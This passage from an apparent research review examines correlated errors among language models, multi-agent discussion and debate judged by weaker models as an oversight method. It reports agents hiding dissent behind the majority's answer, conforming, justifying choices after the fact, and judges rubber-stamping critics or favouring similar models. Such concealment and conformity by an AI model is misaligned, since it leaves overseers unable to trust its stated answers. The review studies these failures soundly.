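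They also tried to improve the group by adding whichever model contributed the most new information. A group of five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for a group of the most accurate models.

### Whether better models share more mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On a leaderboard with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

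Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with how often other models choose the same wrong option. If one wrong option attracts 80% of the models that err and two others attract 10% each, two models that err independently would agree 66% of the time. A tempting option wins the vote whatever the reason for its appeal, but a developer can't expect to avoid it by replacing one model with another.

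Kim and colleagues also examined which pairs of models agreed most. On the first leaderboard, having the same developer was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement on errors. A one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with more than 5 points more agreement, and the effect was stronger when the other model was also accurate. Their analysis doesn't establish why. Accurate models may have learned from similar text, or they may get only the trickiest questions wrong.

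Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure asks how far their agreement exceeds what independent models would show:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, they exceed chance by 14.7 points out of a possible 34.7, which gives a similarity of about 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, not just their final choices.

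Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and, within each group, compared models from different developers. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, which is evidence against the idea that accurate models are similar just because the questions they still miss are hard.

The pattern also appears in recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses in 400 cases:

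| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The mixed panel had far more effective votes but a less accurate majority, so the number of effective votes does not show which panel to use. On a second set of comparisons, about the safety of responses, the frontier models lost most of their advantage and the mixed panel had the most accurate vote, at 71.3%.

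*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that agreement between pairs of models rose from 0.056 for 2024 models to 0.178 for 2026 models. The newer models in the sample were mostly closed and included more frontier models, so release year may not be the cause. Models' agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor.

Similarity between models affects training, partly because a model used as a judge tends to overrate models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen2.5-72B rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct, although Llama had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test. Across nine judges, the preference for similar models remained after adjusting for accuracy.

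Second, a student gains more from a teacher whose mistakes differ from its own. Goel and colleagues trained large students on labels from smaller teachers that had already specialised in the task. On average, the teachers scored 79.2%, and the students rose from 75.1% to 82.5%. The gains were larger where teacher and student were less alike, even after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. Training on correct labels would have brought the students to 86.3%. If such a student also kept everything its teacher got right, it would have reached 89.2%, so the students trained on teachers' labels did not use all of their teachers' knowledge.

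### Estimates and forecasts

On numerical questions, a panel can also succeed by averaging its members' answers, even if none of them is correct. If one model answers 100 and another answers 10,000, their geometric mean is 1,000, which may be the right answer. This requires some models to guess too high and others too low.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open models on 529 questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. About 91% of the variation in a typical model's errors came from mistakes it repeated whenever it saw the same question, so 30 answers were worth only 1.1 independent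 ones.

Different models also tended to err in the same direction. They overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and their errors still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 after this trend was removed. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures of models, and none was significantly better than a team of only the most accurate model. They tested models with at most 72 billion parameters and turned off extended reasoning, so stronger models might behave differently.

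The evidence on forecasts is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers had probably leaked into training. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

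However, Spiro calculates each error by subtracting the outcome, 1 or 0, from the forecast, so both models' errors contain the same outcome. If two forecasters picked unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the questions resolved as "yes", their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. A clearer sign of shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would leave an overestimate of 11 points.

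### Wrong answer keys and disputed labels

When a benchmark's answer key is wrong on a question, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so these models appear to share an error. This matters more as models improve. If 2% of the key is wrong, those questions can account for at most one in 15 errors of a model that scores 70%, but two in five errors of a model that scores 95%.

On several popular benchmarks, faulty questions and labels are common enough that they could account for many of the errors recorded for leading models. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that the share of wrongly labelled or badly written questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, exceeded the error rates reported for leading models. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), between 42% and 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate image classifiers were on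 images with suspect labels. Wrong labels also spread, because developers often build new benchmarks from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a statistical method for finding them. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

Hossain and colleagues checked their own result by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which raised the average correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran this check on the small open models, whose many real mistakes swamp the effect of wrong labels. If a share w of the labels is wrong and the judges' real errors are independent, the covariance of their apparent errors is

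w(1 − w)(2t − 1)²,

where t is the judges' true accuracy. With 4% of labels wrong, judges that score 63% would show a correlation of about 0.01, while judges that score 92% would show one of about 0.43. Wrong labels could therefore account for much of the 0.56 among the frontier models, and the check doesn't rule this out. They are a less likely explanation for the estimation results. Fortuna and Bertalanič found possible errors in 5.5% of their answer key, and removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

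When labels depend on human judgment, the majority of annotators may not be right. In 22 of the 51 cases where all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong, no label had the support of even half the annotators. Excluding these cases would reduce the share that every judge missed from 5.1% to about 3%. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the overlap. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

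Three of the five questions that every model in the Colombian study got wrong are also doubtful cases. One depended on a document that the models did not have, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. The correct options for the other two were "both" and "none of the above". But lucky guesses may be hiding other blind spots. On 22 other questions, one to three models chose the right option, whereas 15 random guessers would average 3.75 correct answers per question. Some of these questions were faulty too, including one with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

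## Experiments in which models discuss a question among themselves

A majority vote loses a correct answer whenever more members agree on a wrong one. Kohli's nine judges lost 229 of every 1,000 pairs this way. In peer discussion, a member with the right answer can explain it to the others. Discussion could therefore raise a panel's accuracy to its coverage, the share of questions that at least one member gets right, or higher if members combine their information. In most experiments, accuracy after discussion falls well short of coverage, and it is often lower than that of a vote taken beforehand.

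### A model in which discussion does not help on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, explain this with a model closely related to the Pólya urn, a classic example in probability theory. Suppose three agents each have an urn with three red balls for the right answer and two blue balls for a wrong one. An agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so it is right 60% of the time. Each agent then adds three balls to its urn, one for every answer it saw, including its own. This changes its belief, meaning its chance of drawing red in the next round:

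| Right answers among the three | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% |

The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a *martingale*. A single discussion may move the agents towards the right answer or away from it, but these changes cancel out over many discussions.

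Discussion makes the majority vote slightly less accurate. At least two of the three agents are right 64.8% of the time before the discussion and 64.2% after one round. By then the agents have all seen the same answers, which by chance may be mostly right or mostly wrong, so they tend to err together. If they ended up always agreeing, the vote would be no more accurate than a single agent.

The theorem's one condition is that each agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it sees, including itself. Identical agents that all see one another meet it, but agents arranged in a line may not. Suppose three agents in a line start with one ball of each colour, each sees only itself and its neighbours, and only the first answers correctly. Their beliefs in the right answer become 50%, 40% and 25%. The middle agent sees all three, whose average belief is 38.3%, so its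 own belief is expected to fall from 40% to 39.4% after the next round.

Agents with different knowledge also violate the condition, but this alone does not help the group. Suppose agent A has nine red balls out of ten, while B and C each have three out of ten. After one round, A's expected belief falls from 90% to 80.8%, and B's and C's rise from 30% to 34.6%. The group's average stays at 50% because B and C together gain as much from A's influence as A loses from theirs.

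In this model, agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them. The theorem therefore describes what happens if an argument has no more influence than the answer it supports, and doesn't prove that arguments are useless. Only experiments can show whether real AI models behave this way.

### Discussion compared with a vote

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a model on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. They tried nine versions of discussion, which differed in length and in who saw whose answers. On average, even the best version did worse than a vote on the opening answers:

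| Model | One agent | Vote before discussion | Best of nine discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

The agents' mean accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts, but results on individual tasks fit the prediction less well. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81.4% of the time and a vote of five was right 99% of the time. When all five agents saw one another's answers, the group was right 76% of the time after two rounds and 67% after five. The theorem can explain why the vote lost its advantage, but not why the group fell so far below a single agent. On professional medicine questions, discussion did slightly better than the vote, at 80.5% against 79.4%.

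To see how many right answers the discussions wasted, the researchers ran a version with an answer key, in which any agent that gave the right answer kept it for all later rounds. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from about 71% to 82.9%. The agents had therefore often found right answers and then dropped them or failed to pass them on. Part of the increase is luck, because the agents can guess again every round and keep any guess that happens to be right.

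A developer labelling new questions has no answer key. When the researchers used the majority's answer instead, for example by having agents keep any answer that matched it, accuracy rose to about 76% after two rounds, roughly the same as the original vote.

### When the majority is wrong

Estornell and Liu argued in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024) that when models have similar abilities or give similar answers, discussion soon settles on the opinion most of them started with. If that opinion is a misconception they picked up from shared training data, the discussion will probably settle on it too. One remedy they proposed was to remove redundant answers during the debate, so that an idea does not gain weight merely through repetition.

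A slight initial leaning can be enough to make a group converge. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a model that physicists use for magnets. Let m be the share of agents choosing option A minus the share choosing B. In a large group, each round changes it to

m′ = tanh(Km + b),

where K is the strength of conformity and b is the agents' own bias towards A, both measured relative to the randomness of their answers. With b = 0.01, agents on their own would choose A 50.5% of the time. If K is 0.5, discussion brings the group to only 51%. If K is 1.5, it brings the group to 93%. The change in behaviour comes at K = 1, although in small groups it is gradual.

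Okawa found a similar pattern when ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano chose stocks and when six copies of one model judged answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the models' sampling was nearly deterministic, small initial biases grew into a consensus within one or two rounds. More random sampling and a mix of different agents each made the groups more resistant to this. A vote could also have reflected the initial bias, but it would have recorded how narrow the majority was.

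### How the right answer can gain influence

In January 2026, two groups of researchers showed how discussion could escape the martingale. Each dropped a different assumption of the urn model.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, dropped the assumption that every answer counts equally by having agents state how confident they are and give more weight to others' confident answers. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had each agent judge the reasoning in the other answers for itself, which they call private critique, rather than assuming that agents learn only by counting answers.

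Both changes can be added to the urns. The table shows the expected belief after one round, starting from 60%:

| Change to the urn model | Expected belief |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Right answers add two balls and wrong answers one | 66.3% |
| Wrong answers add two balls and right answers one | 53.5% |
| Each agent adds one more ball by private critique, which is red 80% of the time | 62.2% |

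The third row shows that weighting by confidence makes discussion harmful if agents are most confident when they are wrong. Private critique helps only if it favours the right answer more than the agent's existing belief does. Its effect shrinks over time because each new ball changes the proportions less as the urn fills. The same advantage of 20 percentage points adds 2.2 points to the belief in the first round but only 1.5 in the second.

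Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach models to state their confidence accurately and to take other models' stated confidence into account. They also started discussions from a more varied set of answers, chosen from ten candidates. With both changes, Qwen2.5-7B scored 93.2% on school mathematics, compared with 84.7% for ordinary discussion and 90.8% for a vote. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, discussion with both changes beat the vote by half a point, 76.9% to 76.4%. The votes came from models without this training, so part of these gains may be due to the training.

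Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing discussion with a vote over the same trained model's answers. During training, the model saw two of its own conflicting solutions to a mathematics problem, which usually gave its two most common answers, and earned a reward for reaching the right one. Before this training, discussion among five copies of Qwen3-8B lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points relative to a vote. Afterwards, it raised accuracy by 4.9 points, from 56.7% to 61.6%. Adding rounds usually raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. Collecting more answers also worked well. A vote over up to 32 answers from the trained model averaged 65.0%, although one round of discussion among five agents uses only ten answers.

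Both methods learned which answers to trust from problems with known solutions. Their results are therefore evidence that discussion can improve when training includes an outside check, but not that a group can learn good judgment just by talking.

A third account gives conditions under which one correct member can win. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares the martingale theorem with a result by Hu and colleagues (2025), who treat discussion as reasoning about a hidden concept behind the answers. Suppose two agents give wrong answers, each twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one. A third gives a derivation that is ten times as likely under the right concept. If both concepts were equally likely at the start, the odds are now 10 to 4 in favour of the right one, even though the vote is 2 to 1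 against it.

This breaks the assumption that answers carry equal evidence. Yoa and colleagues conclude that the two theories are compatible and apply to different situations. Hu and colleagues' result requires at least one agent to start with a response that clearly fits the truth, and no agent has one when they all share a blind spot. The other agents must also recognise how strong the evidence is.

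### What discussion adds to a second look

Models sometimes change their answers just because someone asks again. To separate this from the influence of other agents, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared discussion with reflection, in which agents revised their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing anyone else's. They used three copies of each of three small models and a set of 2,400 questions, of which 1,700 had reference answers. The results below are for three rounds of discussion:

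| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy compared with the opening vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Change in unanimous wrong answers compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

Llama's gain could be due to chance. In all three models, unanimous errors increased by more than accuracy did.

Discussion mostly moved the minority to the majority's answer. Groups that started with a 2–1 split and became unanimous adopted the majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. By the formula for effective votes, the correlation between their errors was at least 0.9 after discussion and below 0.4 after reflection.

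Batra and colleagues also looked at when agents changed their answers. They made each agent choose an answer after it had read the other answers but before it had written any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answer, 65.4% already chose the new one at this point, compared with 22.3% during reflection. Much of the reasoning they wrote afterwards therefore probably justified a choice they had already made.

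Agents still took arguments into account. For Qwen, the reasoning in other agents' messages had about twice as much influence as the bare answers. All three models also gave more weight to an agent described as having a good track record than to one described as a professor, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than an agent with no description. Such descriptions could help a panel whose developer knows which teachers are reliable, but false ones would presumably have just as much influence.

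### How quickly disagreement disappears

Panels of different models can also stop disagreeing after discussion. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven providers judge whether pieces of code were correct, and determined the right verdicts by running the code. After one round of discussion, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. In 96.3% of the cases where a model changed its verdict, it moved towards the majority it had just seen.

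The figures for unanimity and accuracy cover only the 291 of 600 pieces of code for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round. The 96.3% figure covers the 323 pieces for which every judge gave a readable verdict before the discussion and after its first round. The excluded cases were more contested, and they were excluded mostly because one judge often failed to give a readable verdict. Without that judge, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3%.

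Shu then repeated the first round with less information, using 280 pieces of code for which all the versions had complete results:

| What the judges saw before deciding again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing (opening verdicts) | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| Only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
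| The real verdicts and excerpts of the reasoning | 93.9% |

A second look alone accounts for about 80% of the increase in agreement, so conformity is not the main reason these judges converged. It did affect which way they moved. Even when the displayed verdicts were random, 89.5% of changes went towards the displayed majority. Reasoning added only 4.3 points, but each judge saw at most 400 characters of another's reasoning, which may not be enough for a good argument.

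In Batra and colleagues' experiment, about 36% of the groups that initially disagreed were unanimous after their agents reflected alone for twelve rounds, compared with 94% to 99% after discussion. The two experiments differ in models, task and instructions, so the share of convergence due to discussion probably varies a good deal.

Developers can use disagreement to decide which answers to check, so losing it matters even when accuracy stays the same. Before discussion, Shu's panel was wrong 24 times, and at least one judge dissented in 16 of those cases. After three rounds, it was wrong 22 times and always unanimous. A developer who can test only some answers should therefore choose them before the teachers see one another's verdicts.

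Models do not always change their answers during discussion. Qian had committees of two or three newer models discuss 50 opinion questions with no right answer. The models' final choices matched their initial ones in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Instructions to be friendly or hostile greatly changed how much agreement the models expressed but left most of their choices unchanged. Agreement in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that a model was persuaded.

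### Dissent that nobody voices

A correct minority can win others over only if it speaks up. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, model this with three rates:

- c is the probability that an agent that disagrees with the majority hides it and states the majority's answer.
- a is the probability that an agent that does this then adopts the answer as its own.
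- γ measures how strongly open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer, after subtracting moves in the wrong direction.

In a large group where almost everyone is wrong, the few correct agents gain ground if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca. This is true when c is below the critical rate

c* = γ / (γ + a).

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the critical rate of hidden disagreement is about 55%. If agents hide 40% of their disagreements, correction has a strength of 0.36 and conformity 0.20, so the correct minority grows. If they hide 70%, correction falls to 0.18 and conformity rises to 0.35, so the correct minority shrinks. If γ is negative, meaning that agents who reconsider move away from the truth more often than towards it, no amount of openness will help.

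Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models by asking each agent for its answer both privately and in the discussion. Comparing the two answers shows whether the agent answers differently when nobody else can see, though the private answer may not be a belief in any deeper sense. The further a team's rate of hidden dissent was above its critical rate, the less discussion helped. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced hidden dissent, and telling them to value cohesion increased it.

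The researchers also forced agents to state the majority's answer whenever they disagreed with it, and almost all the benefit of discussion disappeared. When they instead prevented agents from hiding dissent, only GPT-4o-mini's teams improved, out of the four models tested. The other three models' public answers rarely differed from their private ones, so there was little hidden dissent to reveal.

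Models that reason before answering hid less dissent but were more likely to adopt the majority's view in private, which lowered their critical rate. Discussion helped these models more when reasoning was turned off. That benefit is measured as improvement over a vote by the same agents, so it does not show that turning reasoning off made the models more accurate overall.

### Knowledge that only one member holds

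Suppose three friends are choosing between two campsites. All three know the same two good things about the second site, and each also knows a different good thing about the first. Each friend therefore prefers the second site, by two points to one, but together they know three good things about the first site and only two about the second.

Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. All three friends start with the wrong answer, so the panel's coverage of this question is zero, but together they know enough to work out the right one. In 1985, Stasser and Titus used such problems to study human groups. According to research reviewed by Mansuri and colleagues, groups often fail because they focus on information everyone already has and seek support for their initial preferences. Open disagreement can help them recover.

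Language models have the same difficulty. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) created HiddenBench, a benchmark of hidden profiles, in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Chu and Shen cite its scores of 30.1% for groups with scattered information and 80.7% for a single agent that has all of it.

A team can fail such a test because its members never share the decisive facts or because they share them but don't use them. Mansuri and colleagues measured these two failures separately. Reasoning models used shared evidence better, but they tended to share facts that supported their own answer and withhold those that pointed to the correct one. GPT-4o-mini used shared evidence less well but shared more of the facts that mattered, and it gained more from discussion despite being the weaker model.

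The type of clue also affected how openly agents disagreed. They hid the least dissent on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out an option and so gives its holder a clear reason to object. They hid more dissent when a clue only slightly shifted the balance, as with the campsites. On MuSiQue, a test in which each clue covers one step of a longer answer, γ was always negative and discussion helped little.

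In these experiments, an agent could share one clue per round and recommend an answer, but could not argue freely. The researchers' model also underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong majority. Teams recovered when an agent revealed a hidden clue, but the model includes only opinions, not clues. Exchanging facts can therefore achieve more than exchanging opinions.

### How much of the shortfall comes from discussion

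Zhu and colleagues measured both accuracy and coverage, the share of questions for which at least one opening answer was right, so their results can show where the errors come from. On their four main benchmarks, weighted by the number of questions, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B were right about 72% of the time after an ordinary discussion, compared with about 77% for a vote. Coverage was 79%. The discussion therefore got 28 of every 100 questions wrong, and a right answer was available at the start for only seven of those 28.

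The table compares this with three other cases. "Available" means that at least one opening answer was right or, for hidden profiles, that a single agent could find the answer when it had all the clues. All figures are per 100 questions:

| Case | Wrong after discussion | Right answer available | Not available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 7 | 21 |
| The same model, starting from more varied answers | 23 | 14 | 9 |
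| Shu's seven different judges | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Groups solving hidden profiles | 70 | 51 | 19 |

In the first case, three-quarters of the errors were on questions that no opening answer got right. Starting from more varied answers raised the share of questions with at least one right opening answer from 79% to 91%, but accuracy after discussion rose only to the level of the original vote. Most of the remaining errors were then on questions where the discussion failed to pick out a right opening answer. How many errors count as missing knowledge rather than failed discussion therefore depends on how thoroughly a developer searches for what the model knows. The 91% also includes more lucky guesses, since most of these questions were multiple choice.

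The estimate for Shu's judges assumes that the two errors the panel corrected were among the 16 on which a judge had dissented. If so, discussion corrected only two of the 16 errors for which a judge already had the right verdict. Some of those judges may also have been right by luck, since there were only two possible verdicts.

When copies of one model answered ordinary questions, missing knowledge was the larger problem. When the members were different models or held different facts, most of the errors were on questions the group could have answered. Such groups have the most to offer as teachers, and better procedures could still recover much of what they lose in discussion.

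## Experiments in which a judge decides a debate

In judged debate, a teacher with the right answer has to convince the judge, not the other teachers. That depends on whether the judge can confirm what the teacher says, which is the second condition of the ceiling argument.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested debate on comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story. The study compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, and human judges did better than AI judges under every procedure. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had found a similar benefit when people debated, but not when GPT-4 did.

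In these experiments, a debater could quote the passage that settled the question, giving the judge evidence that reasoning alone could not have produced.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions that combine text and images. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Such a judge has all the information and lacks only the computation needed to reach the answer, like someone asked which primes multiply to 8,051.

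### Adding a critic when the judge can see everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps in this harder case. They tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge from the same company. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle. A second copy, the critic, read the answer and chose whether to agree with it. After both argued their positions, the judge decided whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its answer and there was no critic.

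The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must produce exactly the right grid. They could therefore check every verdict automatically.

They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, because plain accuracy flatters a judge who approves everything. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct and a judge approves all 100. It is 60% accurate but useless. The F1 score for a class of answers is

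F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of answers the judge rightly puts in the class, FP the number it wrongly puts there and FN the number it misses. For correct answers, this judge scores 120/160 = 0.75. For wrong answers it scores 0, because it never identifies one. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, here 0.375.

The same researchers published the scores for each format in *When does debate help a weak judge?*:

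| Debater and judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
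| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points (hundredths) in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Part of the gain depended on the wording of the instructions. With simpler instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did better under consultancy, and debate's advantage shrank to 7.3 points.

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, but a single critique raised its score for classifying answers from 0.719 to 0.896. A judge can therefore confirm answers to many puzzles that it could not solve itself.

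A single critique worked as well as the full exchange. In the three successful pairings, the two formats led to the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Most of the benefit came from the judges approving fewer wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct answers as before. This helps a student more than rejecting fewer correct answers would, because the student learns the error when a wrong answer is approved but only loses an example when a correct one is rejected.

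A reader objected that macro-F1 favours judges who divide their verdicts evenly, even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this could explain about one point of the 14-point rise in macro-F1 for the larger Qwen pairing. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairings.

### Whether the judge checks or copies

Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairings where debate helped and those where it did not.

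The first is the *critic–judge gap*, the critic's score at classifying answers minus the judge's score when it sees only the answer. The gap was clearly positive in the three successful pairings. It was slightly negative for gpt-oss and only 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pairing, so those judges had little to learn from their critics. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at finding them, so that advantage alone was not enough for success.

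The judges also differed in how they treated criticism. The researchers reviewed correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked something out for itself. In the successful pairings, the judge had done so in 78% to 100% of these verdicts, whatever the format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of them without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one. For the smallest Qwen judge, the share fell from 61–67% without a critic to 25–53% with one. These two judges tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of testing them.

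Elasky and colleagues give an example of each behaviour. In one programming problem, the code had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's code rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and approved the code. When a critic took part, it pointed out the true minimum and suggested testing n = 3 and s = 3, which is impossible because the sum must be at least 5. The judge worked through this case and rejected the code.

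In the other example, the code failed only when n = 0, and the critic correctly identified the problem. This claim was easy to check, but the gpt-oss judge did not really check it. The judge drew up a table of checks in which the entry for n = 0 relied on a special rule that was not in the code, and it confidently dismissed the objection.

Elasky and colleagues say that debate needs both a better critic and a judge that verifies. Their five pairings don't show that both are needed, because both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two. They acknowledge that five pairings support only a hypothesis, and that they cannot separate these conditions from general differences in ability.

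Another, simpler explanation is that the judges copied their critics. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores ended up within three points of their critics' scores, as copying would produce. The researchers later wrote that much of the benefit probably came from the critic's ability and that the judge was likely "just rubber stamping". In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics tend to fail on harder questions, so difficulty must explain some of this drop.

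Copying the critic is harmless as long as the critic is honest and usually right. These critics were free to agree with the proposer and gained nothing by winning, so they had no reason to mislead. Debaters trained to win would have a reason, and a judge that copied them would offer no protection against being misled.

In later tests on mathematics, whether debate appeared to help depended on what it was compared with. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a debate, compared with 0.682 under consultancy and 0.750 when it saw only the answer. The debate had only undone the harm from hearing a one-sided defence. The smallest Qwen judge did worse after a full debate (0.575) than when it saw only the answer (0.625).

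In the mathematics tasks, unlike the code tasks, models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense, so a critic could expose a faulty step without showing that the answer was wrong.

### People and AI models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges who already had an opinion. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics such as supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

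The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments and arranged for about half to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. The AI judges in this table had no such belief imposed on them:

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
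| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. The other changes could be due to chance.

The title overstates the contrast. Most of the AI judges probably knew the facts from training, so they had less to gain from the debate. After it, all but the smallest in the table were still far more accurate than people, who had more to correct and ended only slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing.

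Consultancy did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the consultancy group started about ten points higher than the debate group. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so the difference between their final scores, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, could easily be chance.

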